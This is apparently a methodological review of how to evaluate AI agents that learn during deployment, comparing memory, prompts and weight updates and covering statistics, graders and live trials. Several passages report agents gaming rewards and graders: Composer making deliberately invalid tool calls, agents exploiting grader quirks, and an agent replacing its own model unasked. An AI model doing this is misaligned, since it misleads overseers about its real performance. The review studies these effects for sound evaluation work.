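In the first experiment, the model moved between three unrelated domains (tool use, financial questions and biology), with 500 training examples for each. As mentioned earlier, GEPA's large gain on the financial questions almost disappeared during the biology stage. ACE followed the same pattern, though less severely. Neither method changes the weights, so overwritten weights can't be the only cause of forgetting. The optimizer had no access to examples from earlier stages, so nothing stopped it from rewriting instructions needed for the financial questions.

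Some of that loss may have been due to formatting. The scorer gives zero to a correct answer in the wrong format, and the financial questions require a number in a box while the biology questions require a letter between tags. A prompt that had come to require the tags could ruin the financial score without making the model any worse at finance. An evaluator could check this by scoring content and format separately.

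Only SDFT finished at or above the untrained model's scores in all three domains. Cartridges and In-Place TTT stayed mostly flat or declined. These differences are somewhat uncertain because the tool-use test had only 50 questions, each worth two points.

The second kind of change is harder because the agent has to replace some knowledge and keep the rest. The experimenters compared copies of Wikipedia from four dates between November 2025 and February 2026, and extracted facts that had changed and facts that hadn't. At first the results suggested a clear trade-off. On a scale from 0 to 1, GEPA reached the highest score on changed facts, 0.24 at the third stage, while its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15.

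But many of the "changed facts" were only edits to formatting or the order of a list. The experimenters reran the test without these edits and gave partial credit for nearly right answers. SDFT and SDPO then scored close to the untrained model on unchanged facts, so the apparent damage from self-distillation came mostly from the data and the scoring. Supervised fine-tuning and SDFT learned almost none of the changes, while SDPO and GRPO reached about 0.22 at the last stage, compared with 0.17 without training. The rerun used one random seed, so these small gains are also uncertain.

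This test may have another problem. Each stage has 500 changed facts for training and another 50 for testing. If the two sets don't overlap, a model can't learn the tested facts from its training, so we would expect it to score near the baseline. To find out whether an agent has updated its knowledge, an evaluator should ask about facts the agent has received, using wording it hasn't seen.

In the gradual drift test, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, while the accuracy of GEPA, ACE and GRPO fell. The paper presents SDFT's result as strong forward transfer. However, the last future year had only 50 test reports, so 62% is about 31 correct predictions, compared with about 25 from guessing. A model that mostly gave one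 answer could also reach 62% if most shares moved the same way that year.

The fourth kind of change comes from the agent's own actions. In a simulated Gmail account, an agent might create a label, rename it, and then apply it to a particular email, so that a mistake at one step spoils the next. A program checks the state of the account after every step, and the agent succeeds only if every step passes. Only two methods took part in this experiment:

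| | Model | Source of experience | Success on three-step chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE playbook | Qwen3-32B | Its own attempts | 32.4% before, 46.5% after |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Qwen3-8B | Successful attempts by a teacher model | 0% before, 40.0% after |

We can't tell from these figures whether text or training works better, because the models differ in size and one learned from a teacher. For the longest chains, which had ten steps, the teacher was a much larger model, but the trained agent still completed only 6.7%. The experimenters didn't set aside separate test chains for the playbook, so its gain may come partly from procedures recorded for the same chains. They also didn't retest earlier stages, so the experiment measures how well agents handle the consequences of their own actions but not how much they forget.

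The paper's general conclusion is that different kinds of change call for different kinds of update. That seems plausible, but the evidence for ranking the methods is weak. The most useful result for an evaluator is the loss of GEPA's gain on financial tasks, because it is large and shows that agents with frozen weights need retention tests too.

### When new memories hide old ones

A memory store can grow without losing anything, which might make it safer than a prompt that an optimizer keeps rewriting. *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2026) tested this with a frozen model, Qwen-Plus, that worked through 200 examples of one task and then 200 of another. In a text simulation of a house, the first task was to put an object somewhere, and the second was to put a *clean* object somewhere. In a simple grid world, the first task was to go to objects, pick them up or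 open doors, and the second was to find objects.

They define forward transfer differently from the definition above, as the agent's score on the second task after practising both tasks, minus the score of an agent that has practised only the second. This measures whether experience from the first task still helps or hurts once the agent has practised the second, so a head start that soon disappears would not count.

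They compared storing whole attempts with storing short lessons that the model wrote about each attempt.

| Second task and form of memory | Second task only | Both tasks | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, whole attempts | 80.5% | 71.0% | −9.5 |
| House, short lessons | 65.5% | 72.0% | +6.5 |
| Grid world, whole attempts | 53.5% | 46.0% | −7.5 |
| Grid world, short lessons | 46.0% | 55.0% | +9.0 |

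Whole past attempts worked better when all the experience came from the same task, but they hurt performance when some of it came from a similar task. In one case, an agent told to put a clean bowl in the fridge retrieved an old attempt at putting a bowl in the fridge, which involved no washing. It reasoned that a bowl on a dining table was probably clean, and failed. Someone who tested only within one task would have chosen whole attempts and missed this problem.

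The average also doesn't show which tasks the agent got worse at. Hu and colleagues split the household tasks into an easy group, which the agent could solve without memory, and a hard group, which it couldn't. When the memory held whole attempts, experience of the first task raised success on the easy group by 4.6 points and lowered it on the hard group by 26.1. The agent depends most on its memory when it doesn't know what to do, so a misleading memory does the most harm on hard tasks. It also received only one stored attempt per task, so it had nothing to compare a bad example against.

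They then varied how the agent stored its short lessons. In the grid world, storing each lesson separately produced the highest forward transfer in the study, +15.0 points, and the worst forgetting, with a backward transfer of −10.0. The old lessons were still in the store, but the second task had added many nearly identical tips about searching rooms, and searches for help with the first task often returned those instead.

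The +15.0 forward transfer shows why transfer scores should be read alongside the underlying numbers. The agent's score on the second task rose from 32.0% to 47.0% after experience of the first, but the same agent with no memory scored 49%. The experience had mostly undone the harm that the memory was causing on the second task. Keeping the lessons from each attempt together gave a smaller forward transfer, +9.0, but a better final score of 55.0%.

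An evaluator can test whether an agent has lost a lesson or merely can't find it by hiding the newer entries and rerunning the old tasks. If the score recovers, better retrieval should fix the problem, whereas an agent that has deleted or overwritten the lesson would have to learn it again. Hu and colleagues' retriever matched mainly on shared words, and a more capable one might have been less affected. They also ran each condition only twice, with 100 test tasks, so differences of a few points could be chance.

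Later systems try to prevent this interference. *LifeMem* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups past attempts by shared workflow before extracting skills, and reports less forgetting and better transfer. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) describes a system that changes only the software around a frozen model and limits how much an update may hurt performance on earlier tasks. A stricter limit protects old abilities but can block useful changes, a compromise much like the one developers face when training weights.

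### Telling a general skill from remembered answers

A good score on new tasks is convincing evidence of a general skill only if the agent couldn't have assembled the answers from remembered ones. Leaving some cases out of the agent's experience is one way to make that unlikely. *Lost in Context* (2026) describes a model trained on solutions to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. The training puzzles had even numbers of disks, from 2 to 12. On puzzles with 3, 5 and 7 disks, which it had not seen in training, the model's accuracy stayed the same or improved. It can't have copied those solutions, though each size lies between two it had practised. The same model also did 26.7 points better at finding shortest paths on a five-by-five grid, which is stronger evidence because that task was absent from the training data.

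An evaluator can also teach the agent rules separately and then test them together. Suppose the database agent learns from some questions that revenue excludes refunds and from others that the company's financial year starts in April, but no question needs both rules. The evaluator then asks questions that do need both, such as what last financial year's revenue was. If the agent applies the first rule correctly 90% of the time and the second 80%, and its errors are independent, it should get about 72% of these questions right. A score near 72% suggests it can use the rules together, while a score of 30% suggests it knows each rule only in the setting where it learned it.

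The evaluator needs to test each rule separately as well, because an agent that never learned about the financial year will fail the combined questions whether or not it can combine rules. The original agent should attempt the combined questions too, in case it can guess the rules.

Xu and colleagues propose building a whole comparison around such combinations, which are also the subject of their theorem. An agent works for many sessions in which it meets concepts only in isolation, and then faces questions that combine them. Four versions built on the same model take part:

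1. One retrieves records of its past attempts.
2. One retrieves written summaries of the rules it has found.
3. One trains on its experience.
4. One does both retrieval and training.

The evaluator would report each version's score with and without the record or rule it had acquired. All four versions would get the same examples and the same budget for training, computation, text, time and storage.

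The separate arm for written rules improves on most existing designs. If the second version did much better than the first, the first version's weakness would come from how it stored its experience, not from its frozen weights. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that this difference can be large.

Other parts of the proposal are harder to carry out. Training takes a lot of compute at the start, while retrieval adds compute to every question, so which version uses less overall depends on how many questions follow. No single experiment can make all the budgets equal at every point. The second score is also known in advance for the first two versions, because with fixed weights and nothing to retrieve, they are the original model. That score can measure what training put into the weights, but it can't count as a finding about agents that use text.

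As of December 2026, the comparison still appears to be only a proposal. The Apple experiment comes closest, since it tests context, training and both together on tasks the agent hasn't seen. But it has no version in which the agent writes down rules, doesn't equalize computation, and wasn't designed around new combinations of known parts.

### Whether context or training generalizes better

There is better evidence on the narrower question of what a model can infer from facts when they are in its context compared with when it has trained on them. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts both in context and through finetuning. Most of the facts used nonsense words, so the model couldn't already know them. After being given "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model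 might have to say whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Other tests required it to combine two facts, or to infer a category's properties from a single statement about it.

Models usually did better with the data in context than after training on it. The difference was largest on a dataset about fictional celebrities, where the training data gave each name followed by a description, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. The model was nearly perfect with the whole dataset in its context, but scored close to zero after being trained on it.

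That zero is worse than guessing among the four names the test offered. The trained model consistently preferred names that had appeared as answers during training, which were wrong here. The score therefore reflects both the model's failure to use the fact in reverse and its bias towards familiar outputs. The gap was smaller in a richer set of facts about animals and objects, where other statements could support the reversed one. For categories with only one known fact, context hardly helped.

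Lampinen and colleagues also ran a preliminary test with new combinations of known rules. They invented a procedure for transforming formulas, trained the model on some combinations of functions and tested it on others. Putting examples in the context worked better than training on them when there were few, and training improved as the number grew. Both methods handled new combinations about as well as familiar ones. This is some evidence that frozen models are not at a particular disadvantage with new combinations. However, the scoring could give wrong answers credit for overlapping with the correct formula.

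In some of the tests, including the one that required joining two facts, a smaller version of the model did better after training on the facts than with them in its context. Training also did as well as context, and often better, when the experimenters first had a model read the dataset and write out what followed from it, then added those inferences to the training data. For the database agent, this would mean training on "the old table no longer holds current revenue" as well as "the new table holds current revenue". A failed transfer test may therefore reflect how the developer prepared the data more than what weights can hold.

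In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (April 2026), Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to recall and combine them in writing before it answered. On questions that required joining two facts, it did about as well as a model with the whole dataset in its context. The skill also carried over to a second set of facts on which it had not practised this reasoning. Adding written inferences to the training data, by contrast, gave no benefit on the second set. On questions that only reversed a learned fact, the reasoning model still did much worse than a model with the dataset in its context.

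This matters for testing because a model may have a fact in its weights but fail to use it when it has to answer without reasoning first. Reasoning was turned off in both the Apple experiment and the comparison of eight methods, so they may have underestimated how much the models learned from training. An evaluator can run the transfer test with and without reasoning, allowing the original model the same amount of reasoning each time.

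The second study found no general advantage for context. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught 18 open models artificial languages made of digits and other symbols. The models saw up to 1,024 example strings, either in training or in the context, and the study tested whether they gave valid new strings a higher probability than invalid ones. Training worked better than context on the language the examples came from. The two worked equally well on different languages, though the models could handle only languages close to the one they had learned.

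Ghosh and colleagues probably disagree with Lampinen and colleagues largely because they used different tasks. In a reversal, the model has to use one fact in a new way, which is easier when the sentence stating it is in context. To learn a grammar, the model has to generalize from many examples, which suits training. Ghosh and colleagues also used models of at most 13 billion parameters, and found that performance from context varied greatly between models, while training brought them all to a similar level. None of these experiments involved an agent learning in deployment, but they suggest that a database agent would apply the fact that a table has moved more flexibly from a note than after brief training on it, and that training would work better for a house style that runs through thousands of queries.

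### Checking abilities that should not change

An agent can keep its new skill, apply it to new databases and still be worse overall. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) reports that some ways of fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on chemistry questions raised its chemistry score while the model rapidly lost the ability to produce valid written reasoning. The chemistry score alone would not have revealed this loss, which was caused by training on examples whose reasoning was empty or missing. Other training methods, such as leaving the reasoning section out of the training signal, avoided most of the damage.

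Changes in a model's behavior can be even harder to predict. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports fine-tuning successive checkpoints of a model on insecure code and then asking them about other subjects. The same training made some checkpoints more likely to choose harmful answers and others slightly less likely. A developer who had tested for this side effect on an earlier version of the model could not assume that the result still held.

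A single average over general tests can hide a serious loss. If six of seven scores stay the same and the seventh drops by 14 points, the average falls by only 2. It is better to report each test's score, and to include at least one test that resembles other work the agent does. The evaluator should run the original agent at the same time, since a change in the harness could move both agents' scores.

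Agents that keep their experience as text also need these checks, run with the text loaded, because experience from one job can hurt performance on another. This happened on the app tasks in the Apple experiment. If the database agent writes worse emails with its notes in the context, the company can stop loading the notes for email tasks.

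## Judging whether a difference is larger than chance

Many of the differences in the experiments so far are only a few percentage points, and an agent's score can vary that much between runs when nothing about the agent has changed. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested twelve configurations of coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software bugs. Within a configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Large gaps remained even at temperature zero, where the model should always pick its most probable token. In one case, two runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning, then one wrote "search" where the other wrote "check". They went on to look in different places in the code, and only one fixed the bug.

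Those agents carried nothing from one task to the next, but in an agent that learns, an accident like this can also affect every later task.

### Why the whole run is the unit

*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one such accident. The agents wrote lessons as they worked through web-browsing tasks. When a map website failed to load, an agent sometimes estimated the distance with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere. Occasionally the estimate was close enough to pass, and the agent saved the trick as a lesson. The earlier this happened in a run, the more often the agent used the trick later. In 17 of 24 comparisons, repeated runs of the same setup varied more with a memory than without one.

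Scores from the same run aren't independent. The independent unit is a complete pass through the task stream by an agent that starts fresh. A run of 40 tasks with 16 attempts at each produces 640 results, but only one example of what the agent might have learned.

Counting the wrong unit can change the conclusion. In the Apple experiment, each arm made 8,720 scored attempts (109 tasks, 16 attempts and five task orders). Adding GRPO to the best context policy raised average success by 2.3 points. If every attempt were independent, the 95% interval for this gain would be about 0.8 to 3.7 points, which looks like a clear improvement. With each task order as one observation, the interval is about −1.2 to 5.7. (All the intervals and p-values for the Apple experiment in this section are calculated here from the published scores.)

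The usual guidance for model evaluations covers a milder form of this problem. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which treat related results as a group. For an agent that learns, the group has to be the whole run. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

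### Task order and luck

Whether a memory helps can also depend on the order of the tasks. In the default order of one web benchmark, the early tasks are mostly easy. One of the memory systems that Ye, Li and colleagues tested scored 1.5 points above the agent without memory in that order, but 4.5 points below when the tasks were shuffled. The 1.5-point gain could be chance, since it comes from three runs and has a p-value of 0.23.

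It is easy to mistake luck for an effect of order. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, trained models to predict traffic on four kinds of road, using all 24 possible orders and three runs of each. Two orders that differed only in their last two tasks exactly reversed the ranking of four training methods on one measure. But the researchers traced the reversal to random variation on the first task, which was the same in both orders. They split the total variance into two parts:

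total variance = average variance within an order + variance between the orders' averages

Repeating a single task order measures only the variation from the model's random choices. Running each order once measures the combined variation from those choices and from task order, which is enough for an interval but can't show how much comes from order. The Apple experiment measured only this combined variation, because a single random seed set both the task order and the model's random choices. To separate the two sources, an evaluator would have to run each order several times.

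### Comparing arms in pairs

If all arms go through the same orders, an evaluator can subtract their scores order by order, which largely removes the effect of an order being hard for every arm. The table shows the success rates that Mirtaheri and colleagues report for each order, averaged over their four environments. Both context policies use the Prefix rule, but one keeps only successes, while the other keeps each round's best attempt even if it failed.

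| Task order | Successes only | With GRPO | Change | Best attempts | With GRPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.6 | 51.0 | −0.6 | 46.9 | 51.3 | +4.4 |
| 2 | 50.3 | 52.8 | +2.5 | 44.6 | 50.9 | +6.3 |
| 3 | 46.4 | 46.8 | +0.4 | 36.0 | 45.8 | +9.8 |
| 4 | 47.5 | 54.2 | +6.7 | 45.9 | 50.5 | +4.6 |
| 5 | 51.1 | 53.4 | +2.3 | 44.1 | 50.5 | +6.4 |

The 95% interval for the average change is

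average ± t × s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the changes, n is the number of orders, and t is 2.78 when n is 5. For the policy that keeps only successes, the average is 2.3 and s is 2.8, so the interval runs from about −1.2 to 5.7. For the policy that keeps the best attempts, the average is 6.3 and s is 2.2, and the interval is about 3.6 to 9.0.

The second result is good evidence that GRPO helped agents whose context included failed attempts, although the size of the benefit is uncertain. Both arms did badly on the third order, so an analysis that ignored the pairing would give a much wider interval, from about 1 to 12 points.

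The first result is compatible with a small loss, no effect or a gain of more than 5 points, so it does not show that GRPO adds nothing to the best context policy. To show that, an evaluator would have to decide in advance the largest difference that is too small to matter, and then find that the whole interval lies within that limit.

The average also hides differences between environments. With the successes-only policy, adding GRPO raised the score in all five laboratory runs but in only one of the five app runs. The intervals apply only to these four environments, and testing more task orders would not show what happens in a fifth. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), an audit of whether networks with memory do better in a simulated grid world, similarly says that claims beyond its test maps require more maps rather than more training runs. The t-interval also assumes that the changes are roughly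 normally distributed, and five changes are too few to check this.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose a company would pay for training only if it added at least 2 points. For a paired comparison with an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size Δ, the number of orders is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/Δ²

With s = 2.8 and Δ = 2, this gives a little over 15 orders. Because s is itself an estimate, a small correction raises the number to about 18, each with a run of both arms in all four environments. Detecting a 1-point effect would take about 64 orders. With five orders, the experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true effect was about 4.7 points or more.

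The figure of 18 is itself uncertain, because five changes give only a rough estimate of the true spread. The 95% range for s would put the number of orders anywhere from about 8 to 130. It makes sense to treat a first set of runs as a pilot, then plan a new set using a cautious estimate of the spread. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) recommends planning for the smallest difference that would change a decision, because the largest gap in a pilot is likely to overstate the true difference. In its comparisons of pairs of coding systems, the weaker system came out ahead in 28 to 44% of possible draws of three runs each.

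Evaluators can also spend their budget on testing each finished agent more often. Whether this helps depends on where the variation comes from. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, measured both sources in 1,030 runs of methods that improve an agent's prompts, notes or harness while its weights stay fixed. For two methods compared without pairing, they calculate

N ≥ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (τ² + σ²)/Δ²

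runs of each method. Here τ² is the variance in true quality between the agents that different runs produce, and σ² is the noise from testing the same agent again. To detect a gap of 3.4 points, which was the median lead of a new method over its best competitor in nine papers, a researcher would need about 10 runs per method on a benchmark of office documents and 23 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Testing each agent many times would cut the 23 to about 3, but the 10 only to about 5.

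In *Memory or a Clock?*, most of the variation came from differences between training runs, so testing each run three times only reduced the number of runs needed to detect a 5-point gap from 43 to 36. The 16 attempts per task in the Apple experiment have the same limitation, because they measure the agent's current ability more precisely but all depend on what the agent happened to learn earlier.

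### Choosing the winner afterwards

The best of many noisy scores is usually too high. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a task where a change to an agent seemed to raise the score by 0.300. When the evaluators repeated the runs, the difference was zero.

An agent that chooses among its own revisions can be misled in the same way. Zeng and colleagues followed 16 runs in which a method repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions and favoured versions that scored well. By the methods' own scores, the agents had improved by 6.9 to 9.0 points, but when the researchers retested the saved versions, the change ranged from −3.2 to +0.4 points. The score reported for a version should therefore not be the one used to select it.

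Mirtaheri and colleagues also picked their best mechanisms after seeing the results. Four different mechanisms, including one with no training, came first across the five task orders, so someone who had run only one order could have recommended any of the four. The overall choice is more stable. Picking the winner from any four orders always gives the same hybrid of GRPO and retained successes, so scoring it on the order left out gives the same average of 51.6%. This makes the winner's average more credible, but it doesn't narrow the interval for what GRPO added.

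Testing many differences creates a similar problem, because some will look convincing by chance. Holm's procedure corrects for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, applies the correction to every comparison, not only those a researcher wants to report.

The result for the best-attempts policy has a p-value of about 0.003. If the question was whether GRPO helps under any of the four context policies, the corrected value is about 0.012. If the researchers had been looking for any difference among all 15 arms, there would be 105 pairs to compare. About a third of those pairs have smaller p-values, so Holm's procedure would multiply this one by roughly 70, giving about 0.2. The corrected value depends on which comparisons are counted, even though the evidence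 is the same, so researchers need to say in advance which ones they plan to make. This result has other support, since GRPO raised the score in all 20 combinations of environment and order. If each combination were an independent coin toss, all 20 would land the same way about twice in a million tries, a probability low enough to remain significant after even the strictest of these corrections.

### Differences between differences

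The interaction between context and training is calculated from four noisy scores. If their errors were independent and equally large, its variance would be twice that of a difference between two scores, and an evaluator would need twice as many runs per score for the same precision. The same is true when comparing how much two agents gained from experience, because each gain is a difference between an agent's score and a baseline.

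Pairing can also help a great deal here. For GRPO and the best context policy, the interactions in the five orders are −9.1, −5.4, −4.6, −4.4 and −6.2, which average about −6, with an interval of −8.3 to −3.6. So there is better evidence that the two gains overlap than that GRPO adds anything to this policy. The interval is fairly narrow because the orders where training helped most on its own were often the ones where it helped most alongside context.

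The figures for single environments are much less certain. On the database tasks, the interaction of −1.0 has an interval of about −7 to 5, so the gains may have overlapped substantially or reinforced each other. On the app tasks, the loss of nearly 4 points from adding GRPO to context has an interval of about −16 to 8, so it could easily be chance.

### Faulty graders and lost attempts

More runs average out a grader's random mistakes but not its consistent ones. Zeng and colleagues found a spreadsheet grader that didn't recalculate formulas, so it treated every cell containing one as empty. Adding a sentence telling the agent to write values instead of formulas raised three models' scores by 26 to 40 points. When the researchers fixed this and other faulty evaluations, the median gain from the methods they audited fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

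This kind of error makes it especially hard to judge whether an agent has learned, because an agent that keeps its experience can discover the grader's quirk from feedback, while its stateless copy can't. The resulting gain is repeatable and comes from experience, but the agent has learned about the grader rather than the job. Wrong verdicts can also do lasting damage. Ye, Li and colleagues found cases in which a grader rejected correct work and the agent wrote a false lesson to explain its supposed failure. Checking a sample of verdicts by hand, separately for each arm, would help to find both problems.

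Crashes and timeouts can also bias the comparison if they are more common in one arm, for example because of long contexts. In the Apple experiment, the software rejected a run if infrastructure faults caused the loss of at least four attempts and more than 5% of the total. In the remaining runs, lost attempts counted as failures. At a success rate of 50%, losing 5% of attempts would lower the score by about 2.5 points, which is more than GRPO seemed to add to the best context policy. An evaluator can check for this bias by calculating the result twice, once with lost attempts counted as failures and once with them excluded.

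A fault that affects every arm equally is less serious. A scoring error made one of the 22 laboratory tasks impossible to pass. This lowers the highest possible score in that environment to about 95%, but it doesn't favour any arm.

### What a report should state

To check a claim that an agent's gain came from its context, its weights or both, a reader needs to know:

- what each arm carried from one task to the next, what the evaluator reset, and which versions of the model and harness it used
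- how many attempts, how much feedback and how much computation each arm received, including training and the upkeep of notes
- how many independent runs there were, how the evaluator chose the task orders, and whether the arms shared them
- the score of every arm in every run, so that readers can calculate paired differences themselves
- the size of each difference with its interval, and whether the interval treats runs, tasks or attempts as the unit
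- every arm and comparison the evaluator tried, which ones were planned in advance, and how the evaluator chose any "best" version
- the smallest difference that would matter in practice
- known grader errors, lost attempts in each arm, and any runs left out

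## Attributing gains in live use, where agents cannot be reset

In a laboratory, an evaluator can give the same question to an agent that has kept its experience and to a fresh copy, restore the database between attempts, and check both answers against a known solution. A company whose sales-database agent has worked for six months can do little of this. Its employees ask each question once, the data has changed since, and nobody wrote an answer key, so the company has to judge success by signs such as whether an employee used the answer or complained about it. The controls for longer prompts and extra attempts and the four-arm comparison of context and weights still matter, but the company has to run them without disrupting its employees' work.

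### What else can make the score rise

The host may upgrade the model without changing its name, often at the same time as engineers change the harness. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes how the coding tool Cursor adapts its prompts and tools to each model, and even to different versions of one model. *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) reports that the product now has a new name and a rebuilt agent. These changes would disrupt any comparison of scores from before and after them.

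Gains from engineering can easily be mistaken for learning, as with Bugbot, Cursor's agent for finding bugs in proposed code changes. Its resolution rate is the share of reported bugs that developers fix before they merge the code. In *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, Zhao reports that this rate rose from 52% in July 2025 to 78% by the time Bugbot began writing rules for itself from developers' reactions. Zhao attributes the whole rise to earlier offline experiments, not to the learned rules. In *Building a better Bugbot*, Kaplan counts 40 major experiments and says the largest gains came from letting the agent decide where to look instead of following fixed steps.

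Zhao doesn't compare results with and without the learned rules. More than 110,000 repositories had turned learning on but had produced only about 44,000 rules, so at least about 60% of them can't have had a rule of their own. According to Cursor's *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support*, the rules arrived in the same release as access to outside tools, so a later rise in the resolution rate wouldn't show that the rules had worked.

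The requests can change too. Anthropic's March report on how people use Claude (2026) found that coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations in three months, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. A shift like this can raise or lower an agent's average score even if the agent hasn't changed. Requests can also get harder, which can hide real learning. Jain reports in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that the problems in Cursor's own benchmark, which come from its engineers' real sessions, roughly doubled in size between the first version and the current one as the team added harder work.

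Users may also learn to ask better questions. Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users. The gap was about 3 points among people doing the same narrow kind of task, and about 4 after further controls for the model, the country and the type of use. Claude judged which conversations succeeded. The gap may exist because people learn to use the model, or because early adopters were more skilled from the start.

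Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison also leaves out people who signed up long ago and then gave up. Such departures alone can raise a score. Suppose 60 employees get correct answers 80% of the time, another 40 get them 30% of the time, and everyone asks the same number of questions. The average is 60%. If half of the second group stop using the agent, the average rises to 67.5%, although nobody who stayed gets better answers.

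An agent can also raise its success rate by attempting less. Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, trains on whether users accept its suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

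0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best to show nothing when p is below 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes and the two models had the same opportunities, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Users saw fewer bad suggestions, which is a real improvement, but the acceptance rate alone would suggest that the model had become much better at predicting edits.

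### Recording the agent's state with every task

A company can't separate these causes afterwards unless it knows what the agent consisted of when it handled each request. It should record, for every task:

- the exact model version, and a fingerprint of the weights and any adapter
- a snapshot of the memory store, and the text from it that reached the context
- the harness version, with its prompts, tools and settings
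- the request, a code for the user, the date, and the version of the data the agent worked on
- the experimental group, if there is one, and the outcome, including requests that the user abandoned

A weight fingerprint is a short code computed from the model's files. It changes if any number in them changes, but it can't show what effect the change had. A company should check the fingerprint even if it believes its weights are frozen, because an agent doing maintenance may replace the model it runs on without being told to, as Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* reported in September 2026.

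A company that rents its model can't compute a fingerprint of the model's files because it never sees them. It can, however, ask the host for a fixed version and run the same few hundred test questions every week, in the same harness and without the agent's notes. If the score changes by more than chance would explain, something other than the notes has changed.

These records take up storage and raise privacy problems. If a customer withdraws consent, the company has to delete their data from old snapshots as well as from the current notes, and may then be unable to reproduce the agent exactly.

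### Switching memory on at random

The most reliable way to measure the effect of an agent's memory in live use is to switch it on for a random half of users or tasks and compare them with the other half over the same period. A model upgrade or a month of easier tasks then affects both groups about equally.

Randomizing by task measures a different effect from randomizing by person. If the company hides the notes on a random tenth of questions, it measures how much the existing notes help at that moment, and accepts somewhat worse answers on those questions. If it randomly assigns employees to an agent with or without memory for several months, it measures all the effects of memory, including indirect ones such as employees bringing harder questions because they trust the agent more. The company then has to count everyone it assigned, including those who stopped using the agent, for example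 by comparing correct answers per assigned employee instead of per question.

Both versions assume that one group's treatment doesn't affect the other group. A shared memory breaks this assumption. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, stores facts about each code repository. According to GitHub, different Copilot agents can use the same facts, but they create them only from the work of people who have the memory switched on. If GitHub assigned individual developers to the two groups, the memory would fill from only some of a team's work, and the trial might underestimate its value. Assigning whole repositories avoids this but leaves fewer independent units.

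GitHub (2026) ran live trials of this memory, which stores facts with references to the lines of code that support them. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes with memory and 83% without it. Feedback on the code-review agent's comments was 77% positive with memory and 75% positive without it. GitHub reports p-values below 0.00001 for both differences but does not give the sample sizes or the unit of assignment.

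The missing unit could matter a lot. For a 2-point difference to reach a p-value of 0.00001, two equal groups would need about 18,000 independent ratings each, but ratings from the same repository are probably correlated. If each repository supplied 20 ratings with a correlation of 0.1, the variance would be 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large, and the p-value would rise to about 0.01. The 7-point difference in merges is easier to believe. The two trials are good evidence that switching on the memory helped, but they don't show how much of the benefit came from what the agents had learned, because neither included a group with equally long but irrelevant memories or one with a guide written by the repository's developers.

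### Comparing old and new weights

To measure the effect of a weight update, the company gives some users the old weights and others the new ones, with the same harness and the same notes in both groups. It also has to stop the agents from adding notes during the trial, or the two groups will soon have different memories. Running two models costs more, and if the update is an improvement, half of the users have to wait for it.

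The live training of Cursor's Composer model comes closest to this design among published cases. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that each round uses billions of tokens from users' sessions and that they check every new checkpoint on benchmarks before release. In a live trial with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and latency fell by 10.3%.

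Jackson and colleagues don't give sample sizes, margins of error or the underlying rates, and it is unclear whether the percentages are relative. The faster responses may also explain some of the drop in complaints. Most importantly, the trial didn't include a comparison model that received the same amount of extra training on simulated tasks. Without one, the results can suggest that the new weights were better, but not that the model learned something from live use that it would not have learned from ordinary training.

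The measures also resemble the rewards the model trained on. At one point, Composer learned to make deliberately invalid tool calls on tasks it would probably fail, because training discarded examples with invalid calls. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. An agent that edits only when success is likely will have a larger share of its edits kept. The engineers changed the reward after noticing that editing had dropped, but an evaluator who looked only at the share of edits kept might have seen an improvement.

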